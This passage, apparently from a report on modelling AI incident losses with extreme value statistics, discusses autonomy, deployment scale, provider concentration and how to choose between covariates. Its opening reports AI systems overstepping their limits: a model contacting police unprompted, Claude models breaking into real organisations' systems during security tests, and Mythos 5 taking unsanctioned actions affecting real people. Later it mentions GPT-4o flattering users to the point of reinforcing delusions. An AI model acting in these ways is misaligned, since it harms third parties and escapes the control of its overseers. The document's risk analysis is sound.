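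A frontier capability score would have misplaced this incident, because that summer's frontier included Claude Mythos 5, a far stronger model that had nothing to do with the tip. The involved-model value would correctly be low, but it wouldn't reflect how the system came to contact the police. That happened because the system had live internet access, a loosely defined task and nobody approving its actions. Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which changes what the models can reach without changing their capability.

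More serious cases also involved access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An analyst who coded these incidents from the test's documentation would have recorded "no internet access". The index should therefore use the access a system actually had, which may become known only after the incident.

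In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Haiku 4.5 and Mythos 5 both had internet access, and the stronger model's actions appear to have been more serious. This difference may not be due to capability alone, because Mythos 5 was also attempting a hacking task with its usual cyber safeguards turned off.

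These incidents are good evidence that access affects whether harm can happen, but weaker evidence that it affects how large the harm is. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases in its October 9 report as minimal, and none looks likely to pass a $1 million threshold. If removing internet access prevents an incident, that effect belongs in the equation for the rate of exceedances rather than the one for σ.

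Permissions affect the size of a loss more directly when they are themselves amounts, such as spending limits. Property insurers, who cover buildings of different values, often model a loss as a share of the insured value. An analyst could similarly model a loss caused by an agent as a share of its spending limit. This would work best for the direct part of the loss, because the costs of lawsuits and lost business could exceed the limit.

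### Levels belong to deployments

The same model can run at autonomy level 1 in one company and level 5 in another, so an analyst can't look up a model's autonomy the way they can look up its ECI. They need to know how the particular system was set up when it failed, which news reports rarely include. The draft European reporting template would require the exact software version, but even that wouldn't show whether a user had turned off approvals.

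Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would lapse if the developer changed the agent's tools or environment, so a series of certificates would show when the agent changed, which a severity model needs to know. But each certificate would give only the maximum level, and the owner might have run the agent at a lower one.

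Insurers may be better placed to collect the settings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they ask about a system's safeguards and base prices partly on its specifications. Underwriters' impressions may be unreliable. The paper reports that nearly half of surveyed Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five surveyed businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Logs of permissions and approvals would be more reliable than a questionnaire.

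Autonomy levels vary between deployments, so two incidents on the same day can have different values even if they involve the same model. This helps to separate the index's effect from the effect of time. But a frontier value, meaning the highest level in use at a given time, is almost useless because it has probably been 5 since 2023, when someone could already have let a weak agent run without approval.

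Forecasts need the future mix of autonomy levels. Suppose σ is $1 million for systems that need approval and $4 million for those that don't, with ξ at 0.5 for both. If systems without approval account for 20% of exceedances, the chance of an excess above $10 million is about 6%. Raising their share to 40% increases the chance to nearly 10%, even though neither σ has changed.

The index is poorly suited to deliberate misuse. A criminal who uses a cloned voice to steal $5 million may direct every step, which puts the voice generator at level 1. Including many such cases would make low autonomy look dangerous, so an autonomy index should cover only malfunctions.

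### People give autonomy to systems they trust

The hardest problem is that owners don't grant autonomy at random. They tend to give it to agents that have performed well, or for jobs where a mistake would be cheap. Suppose removing approval always doubles σ, but owners mostly remove it for small jobs:

| | Exceedances with approval | σ with approval | Exceedances without approval | σ without approval |
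|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small jobs | 10 | $1 million | 45 | $2 million |
| Large jobs | 40 | $4 million | 5 | $8 million |
| All jobs, averaging log σ | 50 | $3.0 million | 50 | $2.3 million |

If a model included only approval, its estimate of σ would be about 24% lower without approval than with it. An insurer using that estimate might then offer a discount for removing approval, even though approval halves the scale of losses.

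Signs of this pattern appear in Anthropic's data. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk but 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks that a system was working scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the riskiest seem to have been security tests rather than real work.

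Selection can also exaggerate the effect of autonomy. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones, probably in part because approving every step of a long job is impractical. If complex jobs also involve more money, systems that act without approval will have larger losses even if approval does nothing to reduce them. An analyst therefore can't assume that the estimate always understates the true effect.

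Adding the size of the job to the model would solve the problem in the table, because σ doubles within each type of job when the agent no longer needs approval. The agent's spending limit or the value of the data it can change could measure the job's size. The owner's trust in the agent is harder to record. Changes that owners didn't choose would be more informative, such as a software update that turns on automatic approval for every customer at once. An analyst could compare losses before and after the update if the vendor didn't release a better model on the same day.

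## Is deployment scale a covariate for severity or a measure of exposure?

The last of the five candidates is deployment scale, meaning how widely people and businesses use AI systems. Wider use mainly increases the number of incidents. If twice as many wholesalers run the same purchasing agent and nothing else changes, we should expect about twice as many serious errors, each costing about as much as before. Scale belongs in the severity part of the model only if it makes individual incidents larger, as when a faulty update reaches all of a provider's customers at once.

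### Where scale enters the model

The equation for the rate of exceedances can include the amount of use directly:

expected exceedances = E × e^(c + d·x)

E is the exposure, such as miles driven or messages sent, and x is a capability index. The data determine c and d, just as they determine a and b in the equation for σ. Doubling E doubles the expected number of exceedances but leaves σ unchanged. If more capable systems fail less often per mile or per message, d is negative.

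Whether wider use raises frequency or severity can depend on how the analyst counts incidents. Suppose the faulty chatbot in the earlier example had affected 20,000 customers instead of 2,000. Counting each customer's loss separately would give ten times as many incidents, while counting the fault as one incident would raise its loss from $6 million to $60 million.

The second method suits this model better because the losses have one cause. The usual rate models assume that incidents happen independently, but 20,000 losses from one fault aren't independent. Insurance contracts deal with this through aggregation clauses, which define when several losses count as one event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI policies should specify what has to link the losses.

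The total use of AI measures exposure and belongs in the rate equation. The number of customers who rely on the failed system can affect the size of the loss, so it is a possible covariate for σ.

### Why record losses grow with use

Suppose ten losses a year exceed the $1 million threshold, with σ at $1 million and ξ at 0.5, and use then grows 3.8-fold. About 38 losses a year will then exceed the threshold. Each still has a 2.8% chance of exceeding it by more than $10 million, but the chance of at least one such loss in a year rises from 24% to 65%.

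The largest of n excesses is usually near the level that one excess in n passes, which is

σ(n^ξ − 1)/ξ

When n is large, the −1 hardly matters, which gives the n^ξ growth mentioned earlier. If there are 3.8 times as many incidents, the largest is about 1.9 times as big with ξ at 0.5 and 2.9 times as big with ξ at 0.8.

An analyst who models only the largest loss of each year can easily mistake an increase in the number of losses for rising severity. The scale parameter of the yearly maxima grows as n^ξ, where n is the number of losses above the threshold in a year and ξ is the shape parameter. If n increases in proportion to use and ξ is 0.5, a regression of the log scale parameter on the logarithm of use will give a coefficient b of 0.5 even when use has no effect on the size of individual losses. Flood studies can use yearly maxima more safely because the number of storms that reach a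 river doesn't grow several-fold in two years.

Modelling individual exceedances avoids the problem. Each loss counts once, whether it happened in a year with ten exceedances or 38, so the extra losses make the estimate of σ more precise without pushing it upwards. The rate equation accounts for the growth in the number of exceedances.

This works only if the records include every loss above a fixed amount, or at least a fair sample of those losses. Suppose journalists cover only the ten most expensive AI failures each year, however many occur. When exceedances rise from ten to 38, the smallest loss covered rises from about $1 million to about $2.9 million. The scale of the recorded losses, measured from that new cut-off, is $1.95 million, almost twice the original σ. The analyst would again find a severity trend that came entirely from wider use.

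### Incidents per unit of use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up whose staff led the report, combined four series into an index of incidents involving generative or frontier AI:

- **Public incidents** come from the AI Incident Database.
- **OpenAI's disclosures** cover notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, the company's own moderation actions, and content it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.
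- **Anthropic's disclosures** cover banned accounts and content reported to the same centre.
- **Lawsuits** come from a George Washington University database, which had 173 relevant cases filed between 2023 and 2025.

The usage index has five series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, tokens processed by AI providers, and business spending on access to models through an API (the interface other software uses to call a model). The company divided each series by its 2023 value and averaged the results, counting spending twice because the other four series mainly reflect consumers.

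| | Change from 2023 to 2025 | Range when any one series is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77× | 2.54× to 5.94× |
| Usage index | 19.26× | 15.13× to 33.58× |
| Incidents per unit of use, as a share of the 2023 level | 19.6% | 11.2% to 30.9% |

Incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by just over 80% in two years. It still fell in all nine versions that left out one series and in 35 of the 36 that left out two. The exception leaves out the public incidents and the lawsuits, so only the company disclosures remain, and they have so little 2023 data that the incident index jumps to 145.8 times its starting value.

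These ranges don't quite fit the stated method. Leaving out one of four series can raise a simple average of positive numbers by at most a third, so 3.77 could rise to 5.03 but not to 5.94. The upper end of the usage range is also too high. The calculation must have treated some series differently, probably those with no 2023 value to divide by.

The direction of the result still looks sound, because public incidents roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled while API spending grew 25-fold. The size of the fall is much less certain. Public incidents per unit of API spending fell to 8.7% of their 2023 level, and lawsuits per unit of spending fell to 12.1%. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures per ChatGPT message fell by just 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement by finding more of the violations that occurred.

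Three yearly values can't establish a statistical trend, as the report notes. Its incident index combines harm that occurred, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in lawsuits. Failures inside businesses often stay private. According to the report, the public database probably also misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest. If the share of incidents reaching the records had halved, the true ratio would be about 39% of its 2023 level. That share would have had to fall to about a fifth of its earlier level for there to have been no decline in the true ratio.

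The ratio can also fall because the mix of uses changes. Suppose agents cause ten incidents per million tasks and chatbots cause one. If each does half of the tasks, the average is 5.5 per million. If chatbots' share then grows to 90%, the average drops to 1.9, a fall of 65%, even though neither product has become safer. An insurer covering agents would be wrong to cut its prices because of that drop.

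If both indices are accurate, incidents grew in proportion to usage raised to the power 0.45. A rate model with a constant number of incidents per unit of use would therefore have predicted about five times as many incidents in 2025 as the incident index shows. An analyst can allow for this by letting the rate depend on a capability index or the date, or by estimating the exponent of E instead of fixing it at 1.

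None of this describes the distribution of losses, as the report also points out. A banned account and a fatal accident can each add one to the count. If safeguards mainly prevented small harms, the rate of incidents per unit of use could fall by 80% while the rate of losses above $1 million stayed the same. If ξ is 0.5, as in the example above, the growth in incidents would by itself nearly double the largest loss.

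### How to measure use

The ideal measure of exposure would count opportunities for the type of incident being modelled. No developer publishes such a count, and the figures they do publish are hard to compare.

TechnologyChecker's *ChatGPT Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI publishes weekly user counts but no daily or monthly ones. It gives 1.2 billion weekly users, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 September. The previous official figure was 900 million in February. In December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI said that more than 100 million of its weekly users were paying. In February it had more than 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. Paying users therefore increased by about 70% or more, while total weekly users increased by a third.

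Google reports monthly users, which include people who open the app only once a month. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's API, up 40% in three months. At that pace, API use would grow 3.8-fold in a year, whereas the app's user count grew by about 54%. An insurer covering business software would badly underestimate how quickly incidents might increase if it used the app's figures as exposure.

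In the exercise comparing incidents with usage, Anthropic's own figures cover only incidents. Its usage is reflected only in estimates of business spending and in any share it has of the token total. A fall in Anthropic's incidents relative to its usage would therefore be hard to detect from the public series.

Each measure has its own bias, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* discusses most of those below.

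| Measure | Availability | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Company announcements, weekly or monthly | Treats someone who asks one question the same as someone who runs agents all day, and misses most business use |
| Messages | Occasional figures, mainly for ChatGPT | Treats a short question the same as a request that starts hours of work |
| Tokens | Google's API figures and outside estimates | Rises when models reason for longer, and includes AI answers in web searches |
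| Spending | Surveys and company accounts | Understates growth when prices fall, and misses models that companies run themselves |
| Miles driven | Mandatory reports in California | Covers only self-driving cars in one state |

User counts are a poor measure of how much people use AI or which models they use. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid for it in April 2025, and that most of the others used models well short of the best. The December figures put the paying share at about 8%. Message counts measure activity better. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives 2.5 billion messages a day from more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025. But according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, the ChatGPT study behind such usage data covers only consumer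 plans and leaves out business, education and API traffic, where a purchasing agent would normally appear.

Token use can rise without any increase in the number of tasks. If a model uses ten times as many tokens to reason about the same task, a rate model based on tokens will predict ten times as many incidents from it. Spending, by contrast, understates growth in use when prices fall. If the price per token halves and spending doubles, customers are using four times as many tokens.

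Miles driven come closest to the exposure measure a rate model needs. Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report their collisions and mileage. Abraham and colleagues had mileage for December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period, the monthly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database was almost flat, while incidents per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. They conclude that wider deployment rather than rising risk explains the number of incidents. But the fall in the rate has a p-value of 0.274, so the data are also consistent with no change in the rate.

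The incidents and the miles may also cover different driving. The full set of 75 incidents includes Teslas driving under human supervision and a few cases outside California, but the state's mileage reports cover neither. A rate is meaningful only if the incidents happened during the miles counted in the denominator. California's own collision reports would match its mileage much better than news stories do.

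Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues use GitHub stars, which are bookmarks that users add to software projects. They add up the stars of eight deepfake tools and give each star a half-life of 24 months, so that it counts half as much after two years. This measures interest in the tools rather than the number of deepfakes made. It misses commercial face-swapping services, and a criminal who adds a single star could make thousands of deepfakes.

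The index's scale may matter more. The index runs from 10 to 100 and serves as exposure in the rate model, so measured exposure can rise at most tenfold. If the real use of deepfake tools grew a hundredfold, the remaining tenfold increase would appear in the model as something else, such as a rising risk per use. The main finding, a lasting rise in deepfake risk from March 2022, held with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, but changing the half-life doesn't remove the tenfold limit.

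The most recent deepfake data show how much the choice of exposure measure matters. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. Adjusted for stars and media attention, however, the risk was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk had really returned to normal or the star index had grown faster than the incidents. The fall in the broader incident-to-usage ratio has the same two possible explanations.

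Insurers can use more specific data than public totals for their own customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends basing premiums partly on how much each customer uses AI, and getting the usage data from model providers. Its insurance partners have seen use jump when a company moves from a trial to routine operation. Revenue or staff numbers wouldn't reflect that jump, even though exposure might have grown many times over.

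### Faults that reach every customer

Provider concentration is the measure of scale most strongly linked to severity. One defect at a major provider could affect thousands of businesses at once, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that three providers account for over 80% of deployments.

That estimate measures spending and comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, which Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) wrote for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They surveyed about 500 US business decision-makers, weighted the answers by each company's scale and checked the results against published accounts. They estimate that Anthropic receives 40% of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) had put the total at 77% a few months earlier.

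Some of the increase between the two estimates may reflect the different samples, since the earlier survey had only 150 respondents. Menlo Ventures is also a major investor in Anthropic, as TechBriefly's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in enterprise AI market* (2025) notes. This matters more for the ranking of the three companies than for their combined share. A share of spending also isn't a share of deployments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* itself lists the percentage of agents that rely on the same three providers among the figures that nobody tracks systematically.

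The combined share of three companies is also a poor covariate, because a typical fault affects only one of them. By the same estimates, their combined share rose from 69% of the market in 2023 to 88% in 2025, so concentration seems to have increased. But the largest provider's share fell from 50% (OpenAI) to 40% (Anthropic). A severity model would predict larger losses if it used the combined share and smaller losses if it used the largest provider's share.

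The largest provider's market share leaves out the size of the market, which changed far more. Business spending on model APIs grew 25-fold to $12.5 billion, so spending on the largest provider rose 20-fold, from about $250 million to $5 billion, even as its share fell. The better covariate for σ is the amount of business that depends on the failed system, measured in customers or money. If a fault reaches all of a provider's customers and the loss per customer stays the same, the total loss grows in proportion to that amount, so b is 1 on a logarithmic scale. If faults usually stay with one customer, b is close to zero.

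In practice, a fault would rarely reach everyone. Providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Suppose a provider has 40% of the market, half of its business uses the faulty model, and half of that business switches to a backup in time. The fault then affects 10% of the market. Backups help less when a model keeps running but gives wrong answers than when it stops working, because developers don't switch until someone notices the errors.

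Having one provider can also make a fault easier to stop. In 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, sometimes to the point of reinforcing users' delusions. The update reached many people at once, but OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. Abraham and colleagues similarly contrast self-driving cars with deepfakes. Uber could suspend its whole test fleet after a fatal crash, but nobody can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied. If centralisation exposed ten times as many customers to a fault but let the provider fix it in a tenth of the time, the total damage could stay the same.

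Businesses that use AI agents can share cloud providers and agent-building software as well as model providers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing services behind AI agents, and it describes a security flaw that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce. Two businesses that use different models could therefore suffer the same failure, and a covariate based only on model providers would miss the connection.

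A few shared faults could change the tail of the distribution without much effect on ordinary losses. Suppose 99% of exceedances are local, with σ at $1 million, and 1% are shared faults, with σ at $100 million, and that ξ is 0.5 for both. The shared faults raise the chance of an excess above $10 million from 2.8% to 3.7%, and the chance of one above $100 million from 0.04% to 0.48%, or about 12 times as high. An analyst who fitted one distribution to all the losses would probably estimate a larger ξ.

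That analyst would need some shared faults in the data, though, and a sample of 50 exceedances would have a 60% chance of containing none. So far, the known vulnerabilities common to many AI systems are mostly researchers' demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss. The closest precedent in ordinary software is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty update cost the United States an estimated tens of billions of dollars.

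The best approach for now is to model shared faults separately, with σ depending on how much business relies on the failed system, and to set b from scenarios like those insurers use for cyberattacks. Claims data may not improve the estimate soon, because insurers are limiting AI policies to tens of millions of dollars and excluding widespread failures of model providers. The losses that would show the effect of concentration may therefore never appear in their records.

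## How can data separate indices that rise together?

Training compute, benchmark scores, time horizons and AI use have all risen since 2019, so each can fit a rise in losses about equally well. To choose between them, an analyst needs data in which the indices diverge, or a reason from outside the data.

Nobody appears to have published an extreme value model of AI incident severity with a capability index as its covariate. Abraham and colleagues came closest with their trend in severity-weighted self-driving incidents, but their covariate was time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market of AI providers in which the chance of an incident depends on a provider's past incidents and its emphasis on safety, but the distribution of severity is fixed at 50% minor, 31% moderate, 12% major and 7% critical.

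The statistical method already exists, but we lack the data to apply it to AI incidents. *An Extreme Value Approach for Modeling Operational Risk Losses Depending on Covariates* (Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert, 2016) lets both the frequency of losses and the generalized Pareto distribution of their severity depend on covariates.

### Equal fits, unequal forecasts

Suppose σ, the scale of losses, doubled every year while time horizons doubled every seven months and training compute grew fivefold a year. The estimate of b would be 0.43 in a model based on frontier compute and 0.58 in one based on frontier horizons. Because the logarithms of compute and horizons both rose in straight lines, the two models would give every past incident the same σ, and no statistical test could tell them apart.

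Now suppose horizons start to double every 3.6 months, the latest figure quoted earlier, while compute grows as before. The compute model still predicts that σ will double each year. The horizon model predicts growth by a factor of 2^(7/3.6), or about 3.9. If σ is $1 million now and ξ is 0.5, the forecasts soon diverge:

| | σ, compute model | Chance of an excess above $10 million | σ, horizon model | Chance of an excess above $10 million |
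|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1 million | 2.8% | $1 million | 2.8% |
| After one year | $2 million | 8% | $3.9 million | 19% |
| After two years | $4 million | 20% | $15 million | 56% |
| After three years | $8 million | 38% | $57 million | 85% |

The change of pace also produces evidence about which model is right. If ten losses cross the threshold at the one-year point, there is about a 75% chance that they will be more probable under the correct model. Ten more at the two-year point would raise that chance to about 95%. By then, though, the insurer will have sold two years of policies at prices that may be badly wrong, and some of the largest claims will still be in court.

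Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. If AI losses also began to grow faster that year, the date and size of that change could favour one index over the other. But the two accelerations are only six months apart, about as long as the average reporting delay for self-driving incidents, so an analyst who used report dates could easily choose the wrong index.

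### What tests can do with a few dozen losses

A likelihood ratio test compares a model with and without an index, and checks whether including the index makes the observed losses more probable by a larger margin than chance would explain. If σ doubled every year for three years and ξ were 0.5, then with 40 exceedances spread evenly over that period, the test would detect the rise in σ about three times in four, by textbook approximations.

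Finding out which index σ depends on is much harder. Suppose it depends on horizons, and the analyst also tries compute, which has a correlation of 0.95 with horizons across the incidents. The horizon model would then fit better only about two times in three, compared with half the time by chance. To choose the right index 95% of the time, the analyst would need about 600 exceedances.

A likelihood ratio test can't compare the two models directly, because neither contains the other. The analyst could put both indices into one model and test whether each adds anything, but a correlation of 0.95 between them makes the standard error of each coefficient about 3.2 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Both estimates could then be indistinguishable from zero even if one of the effects is real.

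AIC and BIC don't help with this choice either. Wong and colleagues give the formulas:

AIC = 2k + 2 × NLL

BIC = k × ln(N) + 2 × NLL

Here k is the number of parameters, N is the number of observations, and NLL is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model fits better. Two models with one index each have the same k and N, so their penalties are equal and both criteria rank the models by fit alone. The criteria are more useful for deciding whether to include an index at all, or whether to add another.

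Out-of-sample scoring measures how much probability each model gave to losses that the analyst had held back. It suits an insurer because it tests forecasts, and it exposes an index that fitted the past by luck. But if compute and horizons keep rising in step through the test period, models based on them will make the same forecasts and get the same scores.

Detrending removes the straight-line trend from an index before the fit, as Faulkner and colleagues did with rainfall. This keeps the fit from attributing to the index a rise in losses that something else may have caused, but it also removes most of the index's variation. If a straight line in time explains 95% of that variation, detrending makes the standard error of b about 4.5 times as large, and the analyst needs 20 times as many incidents to make up for it. The problem is worst for frontier values, which contain little besides trend.

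Better estimation methods would help a little, but no method can separate the indices if the incident data contain no information that distinguishes them. In *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications*, Bader (2016) found in simulations that two alternatives to maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit such models, were more efficient on short records.

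If the data can't separate the indices, the analyst can average the forecasts based on each one. Wong (2018) did this in *An Integration and Assessment of Multiple Covariates of Nonstationary Storm Surge*, using 86 years of sea levels at Norfolk, Virginia. He fitted one stationary model and three models for each of four covariates, gave all 13 the same initial weight, and then reweighted them by how probable the data were under each model.

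| | Initial weight | Weight after 86 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| No covariate | 7.7% | 22.8% |
| Time | 23.1% | 21.0% |
| North Atlantic Oscillation | 23.1% | 18.8% |
| Global temperature | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Global sea level | 23.1% | 18.7% |

The data tripled the weight of the simplest model but hardly distinguished between the covariates, although their forecasts differed. For the surge with a 1% chance of occurring in any year around 2065, the central estimate ranged from 2.16 metres with the North Atlantic Oscillation to 2.37 metres with sea level. Averaging all 13 models gave a central estimate of 2.36 metres and a 5% chance that this surge would be higher than 3.10 metres. With the stationary model, the height with a 5% chance of being exceeded was only 2.58 metres. An insurer with a few years of AI incidents can expect even less help from the data in choosing weights.

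An insurer who gave equal weight to the compute and horizon models in the earlier table would put the one-year chance of an excess above $10 million at about 14%. Adding two more indices that closely track horizons, each with the same weight as the others, would raise this to about 16% without any new evidence. It is better to divide the weight first between causes, then between measures of the same cause.

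### Comparing systems in use at the same time

The most promising evidence comes from comparing systems during the same months, because the date can't explain differences between them. For example, if σ depends on compute, losses from Grok 4 should be nearly four times as large as those from Kimi K2.5, as calculated earlier, but if it depends on the ECI, they should be about equal. Around ten exceedances from each model, in the same kind of work, could reveal a difference that large. The earlier comparison, with correlated indices, needed 600 in total.

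This pair isn't ideal, because Grok 4's compute figure is one of the speculative ones. If Grok 4 took 3 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 instead of 86 times, the compute model would predict a difference in σ of only about 40%. An analyst would do better with several pairs of models whose compute is well known and whose order by compute differs from their order by capability. The incident records would also have to name the models, which they rarely do.

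Companies also choose which model does which work. A wholesaler may use an expensive model for large orders and a cheap one for small orders, and the expensive model will then have larger losses regardless of its abilities. A vendor could avoid this by randomly assigning customers to an old or a new model during a trial.

Deployments of the same model share the same compute, ECI and time horizon, so comparing deployments with different permissions isolates the effect of autonomy. This works only if the owners didn't choose the permissions themselves.

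Staggered releases let the analyst compare regions that get a model at different times. Suppose American customers get a new model six months before European ones. Over those months, σ rises from $1 million to $2.4 million in America and from $1 million to $1.2 million in Europe. If σ would otherwise have grown by the same factor in both regions, the new model doubled it, since 2.4/1.2 = 2. This design needs a lot of data because it compares four noisy estimates. For a doubling to be two standard errors from no change, the analyst needs about 67 exceedances in each region before the release and 67 after it, or nearly 270 in all. The design works better for malfunctions than for misuse, because a fraudster can use an American account to steal from a European company.

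Changes in safeguards can provide evidence too, but companies often make them just after a large loss. If σ is $1 million and ξ is 0.5, the average excess is $2 million, so a company that adds human review after losing $30 million will probably see smaller losses next, even if the review has no effect. A fairer comparison would use safeguards that a provider introduced on a fixed schedule, or include similar companies that made no change.

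All these designs try to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated alternative. It requires a supporting design before anyone treats the difference as causal. For the wholesaler, the alternative might be a human buyer, who also sometimes places duplicate orders, so incremental loss can be negative.

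Public records can't support most of these comparisons. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only publicly reported or voluntarily submitted incidents, whereas developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers work with model providers to monitor customers' controls. Such partnerships could supply both insurance claims and the dates when permissions and safeguards changed.

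### Which variables to adjust for

Adding more variables to the model can remove bias or create it, depending on what causes what. A plausible diagram for AI losses looks like this:

```
training compute --+
                   +--> capability --> permissions --> severity --> public record
training methods --+        |                             ^               ^
                            +-----------------------------+               |

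fame of the model --+

type of work   --> choice of model, permissions, severity
calendar date  --> capability, safeguards, severity
safeguards     --> severity
```

The date affects severity in ways unrelated to capability, for example when courts start to award larger settlements. To measure the effect of capability on σ, an analyst would treat the variables as follows:

| Variable | Include it? | Reason |
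|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Yes | It affects both the choice of model and the size of the loss |
| Calendar date | Yes, if models of different ability were in use at the same time | It affects both capability and severity |
| Permissions | Only to find the effect of capability at fixed permissions | They are one of the ways in which capability affects severity |
| Safeguards | Usually | They affect severity, but if a developer added them because a model was more capable, they are like permissions |
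| Training compute | Not if capability is well measured | It affects severity only through capability |
| News coverage | No | It is partly a result of severity |

Whether to include permissions depends on what the insurer wants to know. Suppose a tenfold increase in horizon raises σ by 25% directly, and by another 60% because owners raise their agents' spending limits. σ then doubles in total (1.25 × 1.6 = 2). The insurer should use the doubling in its forecast if customers can change their limits freely, and the 25% increase if the policy fixes them.

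Job size is harder to handle because a company with large orders may buy a better model, and may then give that model larger orders than it would give a weaker one. Adjusting for the company's average order size before it adopted the model accounts for the first effect without hiding the second.

Measurement error can also make the wrong index fit better. If σ depends on capability but the capability scores are noisy, training compute may improve the fit only because it contains information about capability that the scores lack. A better fit for compute would then be weak evidence that σ depends on compute itself.

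Every public data set includes only some incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database but 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, and urges researchers to consider how each is built. Suppose journalists report every failure of a famous frontier model that costs more than $1 million, but failures of obscure models only when they cost more than $5 million. If losses above $1 million follow the same distribution for both groups, with σ at $1 million and ξ at 0.5, the average recorded loss will be $3 million for frontier models and $11 million for obscure ones. More capable models would then appear to cause much smaller losses. Raising the threshold to $5 million for both groups removes the bias but discards most of the frontier incidents.

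### Smooth or abrupt?

Under the equation log σ = a + b·x, severity changes smoothly with the index. Actual severity might instead jump, for instance when a system becomes reliable enough that people stop checking its work.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, connects jumps of this kind to the generalized Pareto distribution. In his model, a quantity α, which could be computing resources, degree of agency or attack strength, fluctuates around a critical value. The system is stable and the loss is zero while α is below that value. When α exceeds it, the system jumps to a different state, and the loss grows as a power of the excess. If α can go far enough past the critical value, the losses can have a generalized Pareto tail.

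The jump alone doesn't make the tail heavy. If the loss is proportional to the qth power of the distance α goes past the critical value, and the chance of a distance greater than d falls as d^(−k), then ξ is q/k. If that chance falls exponentially, ξ is zero. The paper is inconsistent about how far α has to go to cause a very large loss. Its theorem assumes that the required distance shrinks towards zero as the loss grows, but in its worked formula the distance grows. The worked formula makes more sense, because otherwise an enormous loss would be almost as likely as crossing the critical value at all. The paper has no data, so it supports the possibility of a jump but doesn't show that AI losses have one.

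The choice between a smooth link and a jump strongly affects forecasts. Suppose σ is $1 million for agents with a one-hour horizon and $4 million for agents with a 16-hour horizon. A straight line through these points has b = 0.5 and predicts a σ of $12.6 million for a 160-hour agent. If σ instead jumped from $1 million to $4 million at eight hours, the prediction would remain $4 million. For the 160-hour agent, the chance of an excess above $10 million would be 51% with the line and 20% with the jump.

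Incidents from agents with intermediate horizons could help separate the line from the jump model. At a horizon of four hours, the line gives $2 million and the jump model gives $1 million. With 20 exceedances, that difference is 2.2 standard errors. This assumes the analyst knows where the jump would be, and searching for the best place would produce some false jumps. Past data also can't rule out a jump at a capability level no system has reached.

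Both kinds of model exist for other losses. *Cyber claim analysis using Generalized Pareto regression trees with applications to insurance* (Farkas, Lopez and Thomas, 2021) divides claims into groups and gives each its own distribution, so severity can change abruptly from one group to the next. *Smooth-transition regression models for non-stationary extremes* (Hambuckers and Kneib) models losses at a large European bank and lets the effects of economic factors on severity change gradually as the VIX, a measure of expected stock market volatility, rises. A model of AI incidents could let b change gradually as people hand over more work to AI.

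With a few dozen incidents, the straight line is a sensible default because it needs only two parameters for σ, but the analyst should report a jump model's forecast beside it. For time horizons, the uneven difficulty steps that Nguyen and Fithian found are another reason not to trust a straight line over a wide range.

### Composite indices

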